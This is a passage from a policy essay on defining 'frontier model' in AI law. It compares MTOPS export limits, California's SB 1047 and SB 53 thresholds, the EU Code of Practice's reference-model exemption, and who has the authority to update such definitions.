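In the 1990s the United States limited exports of powerful computers by a number. The measure was MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. The limit depended on the destination and the buyer, and the government raised it as ordinary computers caught up. For civilian buyers in countries such as China, India and Russia, an exporter needed a licence above these speeds:

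| Announced | Limit in MTOPS | Time since the last change |
|---|---|---|
| October 1995 | 7,000 | – |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 45 months |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 7 months |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 6 months |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 5 months |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 12 months |

The limit rose 27-fold in just over six years, doubling about every 16 months on average. But the government left it unchanged for nearly four years and then raised it five times in 30 months. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* explains that the Clinton administration had to keep revising it to avoid harming American computer makers. Congress had slowed the process by requiring a 180-day wait before some increases could take effect. By 2000, when Congress cut the wait to 60 days, the increases were coming only about 180 days apart.

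Raising the limit could not fix the problem with using MTOPS as the unit, because a buyer could connect many small computers, each below the limit, and get the performance of a large one. In December 2000, the US government's audit office, now called the Government Accountability Office, concluded that the system was ineffective, partly for this reason. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* describes the controls as "ineffective at best" in the years before 2006, when the government replaced MTOPS with a measure better suited to modern machines.

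AI compute thresholds could follow the same course. Officials can easily update a threshold of $10^{26}$ operations if the law lets them. It is harder to notice when training operations stop being the right thing to count, as developers get more of their gains from computation when a model is used. A law that lets officials change the number should therefore also let them change what is counted.

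### California's comparator with a year attached

The May 2024 version of SB 1047 was designed to need no revisions. It compared models with one trained using more than $10^{26}$ operations "in 2024", so the level of ability stayed fixed while the compute needed to reach it could fall. If training efficiency tripled each year, a developer would have come under the bill with about $1.1 \times 10^{25}$ operations in 2026 and $1.2 \times 10^{24}$ in 2028.

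A generic drug company can buy the original medicine for comparison, but the model the California senators had in mind did not yet exist. A developer would have had to extrapolate from smaller models, and the result would have depended on whose models it used. A company with unusually efficient methods could have argued that $10^{26}$ operations in 2024 would have produced an excellent model, and that its own new model performed worse. A regulator who assumed average methods would have set a lower threshold and included the same model.

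Grok 3, the first model trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, would probably have set too high a threshold as a stand-in. A regulator might have chosen it because it came out only weeks after the year in the bill, but Epoch AI estimates that its training used more than four times the reference amount.

The bill also defined the measure loosely, as benchmarks "commonly used" to assess leading models, which change over time. By 2028 developers would have been using tests that didn't exist in 2024, and the imaginary model used for comparison would have had no score on them. The state could have avoided both problems by choosing a real model at the end of 2024, recording its results on a fixed set of tests and keeping a working copy.

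The final version had a minimum training cost in place of the comparison. If $p$ is the market price of one operation when training starts, it covered a new model only if

$$C > \max\left(10^{26},\ \frac{\$100 \text{ million}}{p}\right)$$

The compute thresholds in the two versions would have moved in opposite directions. Suppose $10^{26}$ operations cost \$100 million in 2024 and prices halve every two years. By 2028, \$100 million buys $4 \times 10^{26}$ operations, and a model trained with less is exempt. Under the May version, the threshold would have fallen to $1.2 \times 10^{24}$, more than 300 times lower than the cost-based one. But the cost floor was much easier to apply, because developers have invoices that show what they spent.

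The final version also had a separate rule for a model made by fine-tuning a covered model, if the fine-tuning used at least $3 \times 10^{25}$ operations and cost more than \$10 million. Like the fentanyl law, this rule identifies a product by what it came from and what someone did to it, so no one has to compare performance.

### Safe reference models in the EU's code

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, uses comparison to relax duties. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter agree to a detailed process for assessing and reducing systemic risks. If a model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model on a particular risk, they can skip parts of that process, such as the use of independent outside evaluators for that risk.

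The comparison is made risk by risk, so a model might qualify on biological weapons and not on cyberattacks. A reference model has to meet three conditions:

- It was on the market before the chapter's publication, or it has been through the full risk assessment with an acceptable result and the EU's AI Office has received the report.
- The company knows enough about its design, abilities and safeguards. The code assumes this for the company's own models.
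- There is no other good reason to think its risks unacceptable.

The new model must also meet three conditions. The company must not foresee any materially different way in which the model could cause the harm. The model's scores on relevant, up-to-date benchmarks that are quick to run must all be no higher than the reference model's, apart from a negligible margin of error. The two models must have no known differences in design, abilities or safeguards that are likely to raise the risk. Companies must leave a wider margin if they are unsure about the reference model or their measurements.

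This is the most careful AI comparison in force. Every benchmark score must be no higher than the reference model's, so nobody has to decide how much each benchmark counts. It also limits the kind of chain of comparisons that led to the ASR XL, because a newer model can become a reference only after a full assessment, and a model that avoided one through comparison shouldn't qualify. If a reference model later loses its status, the company has six months to find another or to carry out the duties it had skipped.

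The exemption for models already on the market is the weak point because it lets them serve as references without a full assessment, like the medical devices of 1976. Only the condition about other good reasons can prevent the use of a bad reference. Quick benchmarks can also miss an ability that appears only with better tools or more computation. Companies mostly know only their own models in enough detail, so each will tend to compare its new model with its old ones, which makes outside checks difficult.

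The code's comparison helps little with frontier models. A model that beats every earlier one can't have scores as low as theirs, so it has to go through the whole process. That seems right, since no older model's record could provide assurance about it.

### Who can update the definition

Any comparator or number that lawmakers choose will eventually need updating. In the EU, Article 51(3) of the AI Act lets the European Commission amend the compute threshold and add benchmarks and indicators as technology develops. The European Parliament and the member states' governments have three months to object to a change, and can extend this by another three. The Commission can change these tools for applying the definition of high-impact capabilities, but not the definition itself, which refers to the most advanced models.

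California's SB 53 gives no official such a power. Maldonado contrasts the Commission's authority with SB 53, which "requires only annual reassessment". From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must review the definitions each year and recommend changes, but only the legislature can make them. The law gives the department criteria for a good definition. For example, developers should be able to tell before training whether it applies to them, and outsiders should be able to verify the answer.

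| Text | Who can change the threshold | What they can change |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The Commission, unless Parliament or the governments object | Compute threshold, benchmarks and indicators |
| SB 1047, final version | A state agency, from 2027 | Compute thresholds, but not the cost floor |
| SB 53 | The legislature, after yearly recommendations | Anything, by passing a new law |

The EU's arrangement allows faster updates in principle, but in October 2026 the Commission still had the original $10^{25}$ threshold in place, even though it had been able to change it for two years. A yearly deadline like California's at least requires someone to consider whether an update is needed. A better statute would combine the two by requiring a yearly review by an agency with the power to act on its findings.

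American agencies are slow to make rules even when they have the power to do so. They usually have to publish a proposal, invite comments, answer them and then wait at least 30 days before the rule applies. Van Arsdale and Frazier cite estimates that this process takes from six months to more than four years, with an average of 3.5 years at the FDA and 1.5 at the Department of Transportation. At the growth rate Kumar and Manning assumed, about 4.1-fold a year, the compute available for AI would grow about 8-fold in 1.5 years and 140-fold in 3.5.

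An agency can act faster by skipping some steps for "good cause", as one did for decades to issue weekly limits on sales of farm produce. The Bureau of Industry and Security waived the usual waiting period for its October 2023 rule on exports of AI chips to China. Congress can also link a law to an outside standard so that future versions apply automatically, as it did when it defined "drug" by reference to the United States Pharmacopoeia, a privately published set of standards for medicines. Agencies can't do this on their own because they have to specify which version of a standard they mean. A federal AI law could therefore follow new editions of a capability index only if Congress said so, and the index's publisher would then control who was covered.

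The law also has to say clearly that the agency may define the term. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* gives the example of a statute on "small electric motors". In 2010 the Department of Energy decided that these included motors of up to 3 horsepower. Manufacturers sued, arguing that anything above 1 horsepower wasn't small. The department won in 2011, before *Loper Bright*, but a court would now decide for itself which reading was better. "Frontier" is at least as vague as "small", and AI companies would have much more money at stake.

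### What a workable comparison must specify

- One comparator for every part of the test. Prosecutors in the Oklahoma incense case used one drug for structure and another for effect.
- A comparator that exists and that someone can still test. SB 1047's May 2024 draft relied on a model nobody had built, while the FDA names a substitute when an original medicine is no longer on sale.
- A measure and a method for applying it. In the AET case, the government's own chemists couldn't agree on how to judge similarity.
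- A margin that allows for measurement error, like the 80% to 125% range for generic medicines.
- An anchor that doesn't move with each approval. The ASR XL hip had 95 ancestors and no clinical trial.
- The number of leaders and how to combine them, if the comparator is a group. The Clean Air Act takes the average of the best 12%, or of the best five in a small category.
- Someone with clear authority to change both the number and the unit, and a date by which they have to consider it. American officials kept raising the MTOPS limit after the unit itself had stopped working.
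- What happens to a company that avoids finding out. The Zencense jury could treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge.
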